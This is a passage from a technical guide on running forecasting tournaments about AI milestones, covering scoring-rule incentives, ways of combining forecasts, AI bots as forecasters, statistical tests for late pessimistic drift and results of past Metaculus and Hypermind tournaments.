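In the model, the most accurate policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements before the second forecast. The forecaster can then take silence as a sign that her colleague may have disagreed, which makes it easier for her to revise. But in Lukyanov's numerical example, this policy produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. It can also be worse than showing nothing if missing a real event counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model contains no data on real forecasters, and tournament participants give probabilities, which they can revise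 by a few points without admitting a mistake.

An AI tournament therefore has little reason to copy this policy exactly. Hiding individual forecasts while participants revise them, then showing them afterwards, would be simpler. If reputation matters as the model assumes, experts whose forecasts are public will revise too little after news in either direction.

The reputation gained from winning can also undermine a well-designed prize. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who enter many contests can gamble in all of them and advertise only their wins. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, which would probably require larger prizes to attract the same people.

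The table shows the pattern to expect on a yes-or-no deadline question that is still open and has had no news. An organiser should adjust the expected path for the scoring rule in use before calling a fall in the forecast biased.

| Rule | Incentive | Expected late pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Score at one early moment | Honest first forecast, no reward for updates | Old forecasts stay too high |
| Average over open days | Exaggerate the chance of an early yes | Reports fall faster than beliefs and end close to them |
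| Sum over planned length | Honest forecast every day, but a low one from people who won't return | Active participants add no drift, while one-time forecasts stay flat |
| Prizes for top places only | Extreme forecasts, and gambles by those behind | Forecasts scatter, with some jumping up on unlikely milestones |
| Lottery based on proper scores | Honest forecast, weak reward for skill | No added drift if the scores use planned length |
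| Real-money market | Profit after fees and waiting time | Unlikely milestones can sink by a few cents, but fees can hold them above zero |
| Public reputation | Stand by the first forecast | Forecasts fall too little as time runs out |

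## Combining forecasts without creating drift

Most readers see an aggregate forecast, which can mislead even when every participant reports honestly. It can fall sharply in the last week because of the formula used to combine forecasts, because some participants have only just updated on old news, or because different people are now taking part. An organiser who keeps every individual forecast with its date can tell these causes apart.

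### The formulas

Call the current forecasts p₁ to pₙ. The mean is their sum divided by n. The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. A third method converts each forecast to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), takes the average L, and converts it back:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Log odds stretch the probability scale near 0% and 100%, so a move from 2% to 1% is about as large as one from 50% to 33%.

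The choice of how to combine forecasts matters most in the final weeks, when many forecasts are close to zero. If nine people forecast 2% and a tenth person forecasts 40%, the median is 2%, the log-odds average is 2.8% and the mean is 5.8%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that a forecast near 0% or 100% can be wrong by more in one direction than the other. The mean therefore tends to stay too high when the deadline is near and the event looks unlikely.

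Averaging log odds has the opposite weakness. If nine people say 20% and one says 0.01%, the log-odds average is 10%, so one person has halved the forecast. A single 0% would make the average 0%. Satopää and colleagues, who average on a similar scale called probit, avoid this problem by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. This adjustment does little harm in July, but in the last days of December it can hide part of a justified fall in the forecast.

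An organiser can also give some forecasts more weight than others:

p = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

Baron and colleagues weight forecasts by recency, multiplying a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day that passes and resetting it to 1 when the forecaster enters a new forecast. Satopää and colleagues instead keep only the most recent fraction of forecasts.

For track records, Satopää and colleagues make the weight proportional to

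(accuracy)^b × (number of updates)^c,

with b and c between 0 and 1, fitted on other questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score, and newcomers get 0.75, which is what someone who always says 50% would earn. With both exponents at 1, a forecaster with an accuracy of 0.9 has only 1.2 times a newcomer's weight, but someone who updates ten times has ten times the weight of someone who updates once. A few busy participants can then dominate the aggregate. Track records on AI questions also need care, because a forecaster who guessed right about one strong model will look reliable on every question it settled.

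### One change of view, several histories

Suppose ten forecasters all enter 60% on the same day. That evening, a laboratory cancels a release. One more forecaster hears the news each day and immediately cuts her forecast to 20%. The last column uses the 0.6-a-day weights.

| Forecasters who have revised | Mean | Median | Log-odds average | Recency-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
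| 1 | 56% | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| 3 | 48% | 60% | 47% | 37% |
| 4 | 44% | 60% | 42% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| 6 | 36% | 20% | 34% | 23% |
| 8 | 28% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The mean falls four points a day. The median doesn't move for four days, then drops 40 points over the next two. If the deadline is that weekend, the drop looks like a sudden loss of confidence, although the news is almost a week old and nobody has overreacted to it. The recency-weighted mean comes closest to showing when the news arrived.

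*FutureEval Spring Results*, a Metaculus analysis of its 2026 contest for AI forecasters, describes the site's Community Prediction as a recency-weighted median. With the weights used in the table, such a median would fall from 60% to 20% at the third revision, so even a sensible way of weighting old forecasts can produce a sudden drop.

Fast decay has a drawback too, because a single revision can largely determine the mean. If the ten forecasts of 60% had been a month old when the first forecaster revised to 20%, the recency-weighted mean would have fallen to almost exactly 20%, because the other nine forecasts would have had practically no weight.

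Recency weighting also discounts an old forecast equally whether the forecaster still believes it or has neglected to update it. Suppose the news was only a rumour, and all ten forecasters read it at once. Three believe it and cut their forecasts to 20% over the next three days, while seven dismiss it and stay at 60%. The recency-weighted mean falls to 37%, because the three who reacted get extra weight simply for updating. An organiser can fix most of this by adding a button that lets participants confirm an old forecast and reset its age.

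Stale forecasts do more damage on a deadline question that gets no news. Suppose that on the constant-hazard question that opens at 60%, half the participants lower their forecasts correctly as time passes and the other half stop updating after their first forecast. With a month left, the active half are at 7%, the inactive half are still at 60%, and the mean is 34%. If the organiser then sends a reminder and everyone updates, the mean drops 27 points in a day. The drop corrects an aggregate that had been too high for months, although anyone who looked only at the change would suspect a bias.

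The median would have avoided this if slightly more than half of the crowd had kept updating, but would have stayed at 60% if slightly less than half had. It is therefore worth publishing the share of forecasts that participants entered or confirmed in the past month.

### When the crowd itself changes

Suppose 20 people forecast in November and average 50%. By mid-December, five of them, who averaged 56%, have withdrawn. The average of the other 15 has fallen from 48% to 44%, and ten newcomers average 26%. The overall mean has fallen 13 points to 37%, although the people who took part throughout lowered their forecasts by an average of only four points.

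There is very little evidence on which forecasters join and leave as an AI question nears its deadline. Satopää and colleagues note that the number of forecasters per question in their data varies with the time left, so their comparisons across time don't follow a fixed group. This turnover could raise or lower the combined forecast. An impressive release may bring in enthusiasts, while a milestone that looks out of reach may attract people seeking easy points by entering 1%.

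A second line on the chart, limited to people who forecast in both periods, shows whether those people changed their minds. This line can also be biased, because people who stay may differ from people who leave. For example, someone who no longer expects a milestone to be met may also stop visiting the site, so her loss of confidence is missing from the data. To draw this line for a prediction market, the organiser would need each account's trades.

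### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

Satopää and colleagues turn the distinction between bias, information and noise into a model. It treats everything that bears on an event as signals that add up to a total Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Forecaster k sees only some of these signals, mixed with irrelevant ones, and they add up to Zₖ. The three quantities are

bias: μ = E[Zₖ] − E[Z*],

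information: γ = Cov(Zₖ, Z*),

noise: δ = Var(Zₖ) − γ.

Bias is how far the forecaster's total is off on average, information is how closely it follows the true total, and noise is the variation left over. The forecaster doesn't know about her own bias or noise, and forecasts Φ(Zₖ/√(1 − γ)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

If n forecasters have the same information and independent noise, averaging their totals cuts the noise to δ/n but leaves the bias at μ.

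For example, suppose the warranted forecast is 40%, which is −0.25 on the probit scale. Suppose also that every forecaster is biased downward by 0.3 on that scale, and that individual noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of ten such forecasts will land between 24% and 35% about two times in three. The average of a thousand will almost always be within two points of 29%, because a larger crowd reduces the noise, but it will still be about 11 points too low.

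The model gave similar results when Satopää and colleagues applied it to real forecasts from four years of geopolitical tournaments run for US intelligence. The questions were yes-or-no and open for up to 180 days. Thirty days before resolution, averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped a little, again mostly by reducing noise. Averaging probits instead of probabilities avoided most of the added bias, but left the bias that individuals already had.

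The same limit applies to the median, although it greatly improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, and suggests that this might be a single correlated failure, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error, whether it came from bias or from one shared piece of bad luck.

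### When extremising is justified

Extremising pushes an aggregate away from 50%, usually with the formula

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

This multiplies the log odds by a. At a = 1 nothing changes, and larger values push harder.

Baron and colleagues justify this partly by the end-of-scale errors that pull a mean towards 50%. Their other reason, which also applies to the median, is that forecasters hold back because they know they lack information that others may have. Suppose ten people start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Each forecasts 60%, so any average of their forecasts is 60%. But someone who had all ten pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and forecast 98%. If all ten people had instead found the same evidence in the same article, 60% would be right. The correct value of a is 10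 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Baron and colleagues used real crowds' forecasts on 80 two-option questions about international events to find the value of *a* that would have given the best Brier score.

| Forecasters and method | Best a | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
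| Others, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The experts' forecasts needed less extremising, probably because the experts believed they were missing less information. These gains are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose the value of a using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. They present the figures as an illustration, and in later work they found crowds for which the best a was below 1, meaning the forecasts were already too extreme.

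*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, within its model, that when forecasters differ in how much they know, moving a probit average slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it. The proof does not justify a large move. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that extremizing adds a parameter, *a*, that the analyst is free to choose, so it is easy to pick a value that fits past questions but fails on new ones.

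How far to extremise depends mainly on how much information the participants share. Satopää and colleagues tested an aggregator that estimates how much forecasters' information differs and typically extremises as a result. It was the most successful statistical method for people working alone, but in crowds made up almost entirely of teammates it did worse than a plain probit average, because it treated noise as private information. Participants in a public AI tournament resemble teammates because they read the same leaderboards and can often see one another's forecasts. An organiser should therefore extremise only a little, if at all, and only with a value of *a* that worked on earlier AI questions.

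### How extremising exaggerates a late fall

Extremising a forecast by doubling its log odds turns 30% into about 16%, and 20% into about 6%. A fall from 30% to 20% is still roughly ten points, but the forecast loses more than 60% of its value instead of a third. If the milestone is then reached, the log score is −2.8 instead of −1.6. A fall that crosses 50% also grows in points. For example, a drop from 60% to 20% becomes a drop from 69% to 6%.

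Extremising can make an unbiased crowd look biased. If everyone follows the constant-hazard path, from 60% to 37% after six months and 20% after nine, the extremised figures are 69%, 25% and 6%. An organiser who starts from the published 69% would expect 45% and 26% on the later dates, and would find the forecast about 19 points too low both times.

The error comes from treating the passing of time as private information. Everyone can see the calendar, so there is nothing to gain from multiplying its effect. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, points to a remedy when it describes extremising, more precisely, as a push directly away from a prior probability, which need not be 50%. In log odds, with ℓ for the aggregate and ℓ₀ for the prior, the adjusted forecast is

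ℓ₀ + a(ℓ − ℓ₀).

On a deadline question, the expected path can serve as the prior. If that path is at 7% with one month left, a crowd forecast of 7% stays unchanged. A crowd that forecasts 20% must have seen encouraging news, so with a = 2 its forecast rises to 44%, whereas the usual formula would lower it to 6%.

A jump to 44% is right only if different forecasters have seen different encouraging news. Satopää and colleagues suggest that attentive forecasters pick up information others lack as an event approaches, so this is more likely near the deadline. Still, the contrast between 44% and 6% is a good reason to look for drift in the plain aggregate, and to publish any extremised version separately, with the extremising parameter *a* fixed before the question opens.

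### AI forecasters in the crowd

AI systems could solve the problem of stale forecasts, because they can reread the news every day, a task that bores people. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The Cup gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, so keeping forecasts current helps. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, mentions that the company's system monitored Vatican newsletters for a question on the Pope's travels.

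Persistence can also make a system's ranking overstate its forecasting skill. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but it also placed 33rd when compared only with the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

FutureEval is a better test of accuracy. In it, Metaculus compares teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −0.26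 means the bots gave it 59.8%, and a score of −12.08 means they gave it about 53%.

The spring contest took the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores then fell as teams grew, levelling off at about 50 bots. Adding weaker forecasters need not lower a team's score if their errors are independent, but these bots have a lot in common. More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus' own, and they all used the same prompt, which included the advice that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome".

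That advice is reasonable on a site where about 70% of questions resolve no. On AI benchmarks, where new records arrive every couple of months, it could make dozens of bots too pessimistic at once, and taking the median would not remove the error. The error would probably be present from the first day, though. The prompt also requires each bot, before forecasting, to write down how much time is left, which might help human forecasters too.

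No published study seems to have followed how AI forecasters revise their forecasts over the life of a question, so nobody knows whether they drift. FutureEval can't show whether they do, because in spring each question was open to bots for only an hour and a half. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* mentions another contest, Market Pulse, in which bots have to update continuously. Records from Market Pulse would be a better place to look.

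AI systems may revise their forecasts by following market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has explored whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. If AI systems do copy prices, one trader who sells shares in December to raise cash could lower dozens of forecasts, which an aggregate would count as separate opinions.

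The organiser should therefore plot human and bot forecasts separately, and reduce each group of bots with the same model and prompt to one median forecast before combining the groups. A log of model versions also helps, because many bots may switch to a new model in the same week and shift their forecasts without any news about the milestone.

Adjustments that bots make to their own forecasts also affect the aggregate. Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that most winning bots already combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. A bot that can't go below 3% will keep an aggregate too high in the last week if the event has become less likely than that. If a bot has already doubled its log odds and the organiser doubles them again, an initial 30% becomes about 3%.

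Developers can erase an AI forecaster's memory and rerun it on old data, which is impossible with people. An organiser could therefore ask the same system about one milestone using the news available in January, June and December, and compare its answers with the expected path. The model must have finished training before the question opened, or its training data may include the result. Running it again with the date changed and the news held fixed would show how much of any late drop in its forecast is due to the date alone.

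## Testing a set of forecasts for late drift

A forecaster whose forecast falls below every plausible path may have had a reason the organiser doesn't know about. The organiser has to compare late forecasts with outcomes on many resolved questions to find out whether forecasters regularly become too pessimistic. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the questions carelessly can make unbiased forecasters look wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

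### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

1. Save every forecast with its author and exact time, along with each question's scheduled deadline and result.
2. Pick a few moments before the *scheduled* deadline, such as 180, 90, 30 and 7 days, and note the forecast that stood at each one.
3. Keep every question, counting an early yes as 100% from that day on.
4. At each moment, subtract the share of questions that eventually resolved yes from the average forecast.

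If the average forecast with 30 days left was 20%, and 30% of the questions eventually resolved yes, the gap is −10 points. Late pessimistic drift would appear as a gap that starts near zero and turns negative as the deadline approaches.

Suppose an analyst skips the third step and downloads only the 432 questions still open on 1 December, out of the 1,000 constant-hazard questions that started the year at 60%. Only 32 of the 432 resolve yes.

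| Date | Average forecast, all questions | Resolved yes, all questions | Average forecast, those open on 1 December | Resolved yes, those open on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 60% | 60% | 60% | 7% |
| 1 July | 60% | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| 1 October | 60% | 60% | 20% | 7% |
| 1 December | 60% | 60% | 7% | 7% |

The analyst sees forecasters who start 53 points too high and lose their optimism over the year, although every forecast was right.

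Counting back from the day a question actually resolved makes unbiased forecasts look too pessimistic instead. Among the same questions, excluding those that resolved in the first month, forecasts made one month before resolution average 26%, but 57% of the questions resolved yes, so the forecasts look about 30 points too low. This happens because the analyst uses hindsight to pick out the month before each success, which forecasters could not have recognised at the time.

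This is easy to do by accident. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* samples prices three days before each market resolved and again halfway between its creation and resolution. It also removes markets that lasted less than a week, which would exclude any quick successes. These choices do little harm when an event has a fixed date, but they make the results unsuitable for detecting late pessimism on deadline questions.

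A smaller error, common when analysts sort forecasts into bins, is to compare each bin's outcomes with its midpoint. A reader of *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets, pointed out that the comparison should be with the average forecast in the bin. In the last week of December, for example, forecasts between 0% and 10% might average 2%. If 2% of those milestones are reached, the forecasts are right, but comparing the outcomes with the 5% midpoint makes the forecasts look too high.

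The other error is to average a question's forecasts over the whole time it is open. A commenter on *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* gives the example of forecasters who put the chance of heads at 50% before a coin toss and at 100% after seeing heads. The average is 75%, but every market with that average resolves yes.

A negative gap can also come from late forecasts that are too extreme in both directions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, separates the two by fitting

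ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the forecast and P is how often such events happen. Calibrated forecasts give a = 0 and b = 1. If a is above zero while b stays at 1, milestones are reached more often than forecast at every level, which is pessimism. If b is below 1 and a is zero, events forecast at 20% happen too often and events forecast at 80% happen too rarely. When nearly all the December forecasts are below 50%, both problems produce the same negative gap, so a tournament should include some milestones that look likely.

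### Whether one revision predicts the next

A test associated with the economist William Nordhaus looks only at revisions. It fits

next revision = c + k × last revision,

and both c and k should be zero for unbiased forecasts. If k is positive, forecasters are reacting to news in instalments. For example, they might go from 50% to 60% after an impressive release and reach 70% only a month later, when nothing new has happened. If k is negative, they overreact and then partly reverse the change.

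When a milestone is reached early, the forecast's jump to 100% counts as a revision in this test too. Leaving it out makes c negative on constant-hazard questions even when the forecasters are unbiased.

Ordinary significance tests also produce too many false positives, because forecasts near 0% or 100% move much less than forecasts near 50%. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, a standard correlation test flagged unbiased forecasters as biased 67% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Standard errors that allow for unequal variation largely fix this.

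The simplest and most useful test for late drift is whether the average revision in the last month is zero. Suppose the average forecast falls from 30% to 20% over that month, again counting early successes as 100%. The forecasts were biased at some point, and the outcomes show when. If 30% of the milestones are reached, the late forecasts were too low. If only 20% are reached, the forecasts at the start of the month were too high, and the fall corrected them.

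### Whether forecasts move too much

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin turned this into a test by measuring movement as the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For an unbiased forecaster, the two match on average:

E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)].

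Here p₀ is the first forecast and p_T is the last. If today's forecast p equals the expected value of tomorrow's forecast p′, which is the martingale property, then the expected squared revision is E[p′²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty over the same day is p − p² − E[p′] + E[p′²], which is the same amount because E[p′] = p. Adding up the days gives the identity. If a question is followed to resolution, the last term is zero, so the expected movement is p₀(1 − p₀).

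For example, suppose two laboratories will each release one model this year, and each model has an independent 50% chance of reaching a milestone. The forecast that at least one will reach it starts at 75% and falls to 50% if the first model fails.

| What happens | Chance | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model succeeds | 1/2 | 75% → 100% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| First fails, second succeeds | 1/4 | 75% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
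| Both fail | 1/4 | 75% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |

The average movement is ½ × 0.0625 + ½ × 0.3125 = 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.75 × 0.25. A forecaster who dropped to 30% after the first failure would have an average movement of 0.2775, 48% more than the starting uncertainty.

That was a 20-point error on top of a justified fall. The test is much worse at detecting small drifts. If forecasts slip from 30% to 20% for no reason, and 30% of the milestones are then reached, the average movement is 0.23 instead of 0.21. The excess is twice the square of the bias, so a small bias adds very little movement. An unjustified rise from 30% to 40% would produce the same excess, so the test doesn't show the direction of the error.

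Augenblick and Rabin's simulations show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the share of simulated 100-question samples in which each test correctly detected a problem at the 5% level.

| Test | Starts at 60% instead of 50% | Gives news 20% too much weight | Gives news 15% too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revision is zero | 52% | 3% | 8% |
| Last revision doesn't predict the next | 6% | 14% | 14% |
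| Movement matches uncertainty | 6% | 62% | 63% |

An organiser looking for drift in one direction should therefore start with the average revision, and use the movement test to check whether forecasters overreact to news in general. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the movement test only if total movement across all questions is at least 3. The test still works when updates are missing, so a forecaster who updates once a month can pass. Random scatter in the reported numbers inflates the result, but only by about 8% in their example, where reports near 50% vary over a 20-point range.

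### Where numeric results land

For a numeric question, the organiser can find the result's percentile in the forecaster's predicted distribution. In the AI index example, the more pessimistic December forecast was a bell curve centred on 490 with a standard deviation of 12. If the index ends the year at 500, the result is at the 80th percentile of that forecast.

Over many questions, about a tenth of the results should land in each tenth of the predicted distributions. If too many land in the upper half, forecasters expected too little progress. For quantities that fall as AI improves, such as error rates, the organiser has to flip the percentiles before checking this. If too many results land at both ends, the distributions were too narrow. The test also works for forecasters who gave only a median and quartiles, since a quarter of the results should land in each of the four ranges.

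The organiser should run this test separately for forecasts made, say, six months and one month before the deadline. If 10 of 20 results are above the early medians and 15 of 20 are above the late ones, the late forecasts look pessimistic. An imbalance of at least 15 to 5 in either direction would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the questions were independent.

### What such tests found outside AI

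Most of the evidence comes from questions about geopolitics, sport and finance. In many of these questions, "yes" doesn't consistently mean progress, because one team's win is the other team's loss. The results therefore show how people react to news, but not whether they become pessimistic about progress.

People who forecast world events seem to change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin tested 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the pattern in the second half. Prices for 286,257 sporting events on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved only 4.6% too much, and most of that excess disappeared when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. The baseball website Fangraphs calculates each team's chance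 of winning during a game, and its estimates moved about 7% too little.

These averages don't show how the bias changes over time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied more than 20,000 sporting events and stock-index options with 955 expiry dates. In both markets, prices moved too much when the result was a long way off and too little near the end. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe a similar pattern in surveys of economic forecasts, with more underreaction at short horizons and more overreaction at long ones.

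The proposed explanation is that people misjudge how informative news is. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 participants a clue of known reliability, then asked which of two equally likely states was true. Participants overreacted to clues that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to more reliable ones. They treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were.

If this carries over to AI milestones, it could produce late pessimistic drift even without bracing. A quiet week is weak evidence against a milestone, and an impressive new score is strong evidence for it. Forecasters who overreact to the quiet weeks and underreact to the score would end up with forecasts that are too low. But this is a guess, and the pattern may not be universal. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* explains the pattern with a model in which people pay too little attention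 to some features of a problem, and finds that the pattern can fail when people neglect several features at once.

In prediction markets, by contrast, long-range prices are too close to 50%. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, analysed 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was larger with more than 100 days to go. Page and Clemen attribute it to the cost of tying up money, although the simple betting strategies they tested would have been profitable unless traders demanded a return of 15% to 25% a year.

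Le found a similar pattern in 292 million trades on 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges. The slope b averaged 1.32 on Kalshi with more than a month to go, and 0.99 in the last hour. If a is zero, a slope of 1.32 means an event priced at 20 cents has about a 14% chance of happening, so its price could fall later even without any late bias.

Kalshi's weather markets erred in the other direction. In their last hour the slope was 0.69, so a contract at 20 cents had roughly a 28% chance, if a is again zero. Anyone who checked only the unlikely events would mistake this for late pessimism, but contracts at 80 cents were too high by the same amount. Le measures time back from each contract's closing time, which could distort the results if a contract closes as soon as the event happens. None of the six categories is AI, and the slopes differ too much between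 categories for an organiser to use one of them to correct AI forecasts.

The size of individual revisions is also related to skill. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to re-enter their old forecasts or make rare, large changes. According to a Scientific American article about the experiment, a one-hour training course given to a random half of the participants led to smaller, more frequent updates and better accuracy.

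Small updates are not always better. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small updates were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. If a strong model has just reached 89% on a benchmark with a 90% threshold, raising the forecast by only two points would be a mistake.

### How many AI questions it takes

Suppose late forecasts average 20% when 30% is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no bias, an organiser needs about

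n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² = 165

independent questions. The number grows with the inverse square of the bias, so a 5-point bias takes about 660. Detecting a shift as small as the chemistry students' 2.7 points would take well over 2,000. The movement test would need roughly 1,500 questions to detect even the 10-point bias.

Other tests need less data. On numeric questions, a shift equivalent to moving from 30% to 20% is about a third of a standard deviation, and detecting it takes about 80 independent results if the predicted distributions have the right width. Detecting such a shift from the average revision takes only about 30 questions if revisions in the last month have a standard deviation of 20 points, because the average revision doesn't depend on how the questions resolve. But the organiser still needs the outcomes to tell whether the early or the late forecasts were wrong.

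All these figures assume independent questions, but one model release can settle many AI questions at once. If questions come in batches of m and any two in the same batch have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 165 questions are worth about 45, and the organiser would need around 610 to make up for it. That is 61 batches. If each depended on a different record-setting model, collecting the data would take about eight years at the pace of records that Epoch AI measured.

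Page and Clemen's way of handling related questions would suit an AI tournament. They sorted their markets into 597 groups, putting all the markets on the 2004 Democratic primaries into one group, for example. They then drew whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result, repeating this 400 times to see how much the result varied. An organiser could group AI questions by subject and deadline. Grouping them only by the release that resolved them would leave out every question that resolved no. With fewer than 20 or 30 groups, this method still tends to overstate the certainty of the result.

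Correcting for dependence between trades in the same market can widen a confidence interval considerably. Le estimated that large trades in Kalshi's political markets were worse calibrated than single-contract trades, with a difference in calibration slope of 0.53. Treating every trade as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.75, while resampling whole markets gave 0.13 to 1.29.

Running more tests raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, so the organiser should choose the main test before seeing the data. The gap with 30 days left is a reasonable choice.

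A typical tournament might have 40 yes-or-no questions in a year. If they come in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each batch, they provide about as much information as 11 independent questions. A measured gap of −10 points would then have a 95% interval from about −37 to +17 points, which is compatible with severe late pessimism, no bias, or too much optimism.

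## What past AI tournaments show

Organisers have run tournaments on AI milestones since 2018, and in most of them forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they usually made their last forecasts more than seven months before the deadline. Their errors show how people misjudge AI progress months in advance, but very little about the final weeks, when any drift towards pessimism would appear.

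### The early Metaculus tournaments

From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that collects statistics on AI, ran a tournament with 100 questions chosen for their value to policymakers. Participants made 2,700 predictions. On the questions that had resolved by the end, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but it may not show much skill. If about 18% of those questions resolved yes, someone who answered 18% every time would have scored about the same.

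Metaculus ran another small series in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no bias in that series' 34 resolved questions. He focused mainly on a larger tournament with prize money, whose questions were commissioned by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the larger tournament's 111 questions had a clear answer.

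Prieto recorded the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's predicted distribution when the question closed, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Over the whole tournament, the results were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they should be for an unbiased forecaster. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and these errors cancelled out. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain the error.

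Prieto questions whether all of these indicators measure AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. An organiser who wants to know whether forecasters are pessimistic about AI capabilities should therefore test the benchmark questions separately, and decide to do so before seeing the results.

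The forecasts were not very informative either. On Metaculus' log score for numeric questions, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Prieto doesn't think any of the largest errors were near misses caused by a paper published just before the deadline. When the crowd expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

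Prieto also checked whether accuracy depended on the time between a question's closing date and its resolution, which ranged from less than a year to about two years, and found no effect. This result doesn't show whether forecasts drift as a deadline approaches, because drift is a change in the forecasts on the same question, and he compared different questions, using one forecast from each. A question that closes two years before it resolves also has no forecasts from the final month.

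An earlier analysis that Prieto cites found that Metaculus forecasts on AI were less accurate on questions with more updates, and when the updates carried less information. Forecasters may have been reacting to noise, or harder questions may attract more updates.

### A benchmark that jumped on the last day

Jacob Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind opened in August 2021, when the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted the record on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The table gives their forecasts for the first year.

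| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
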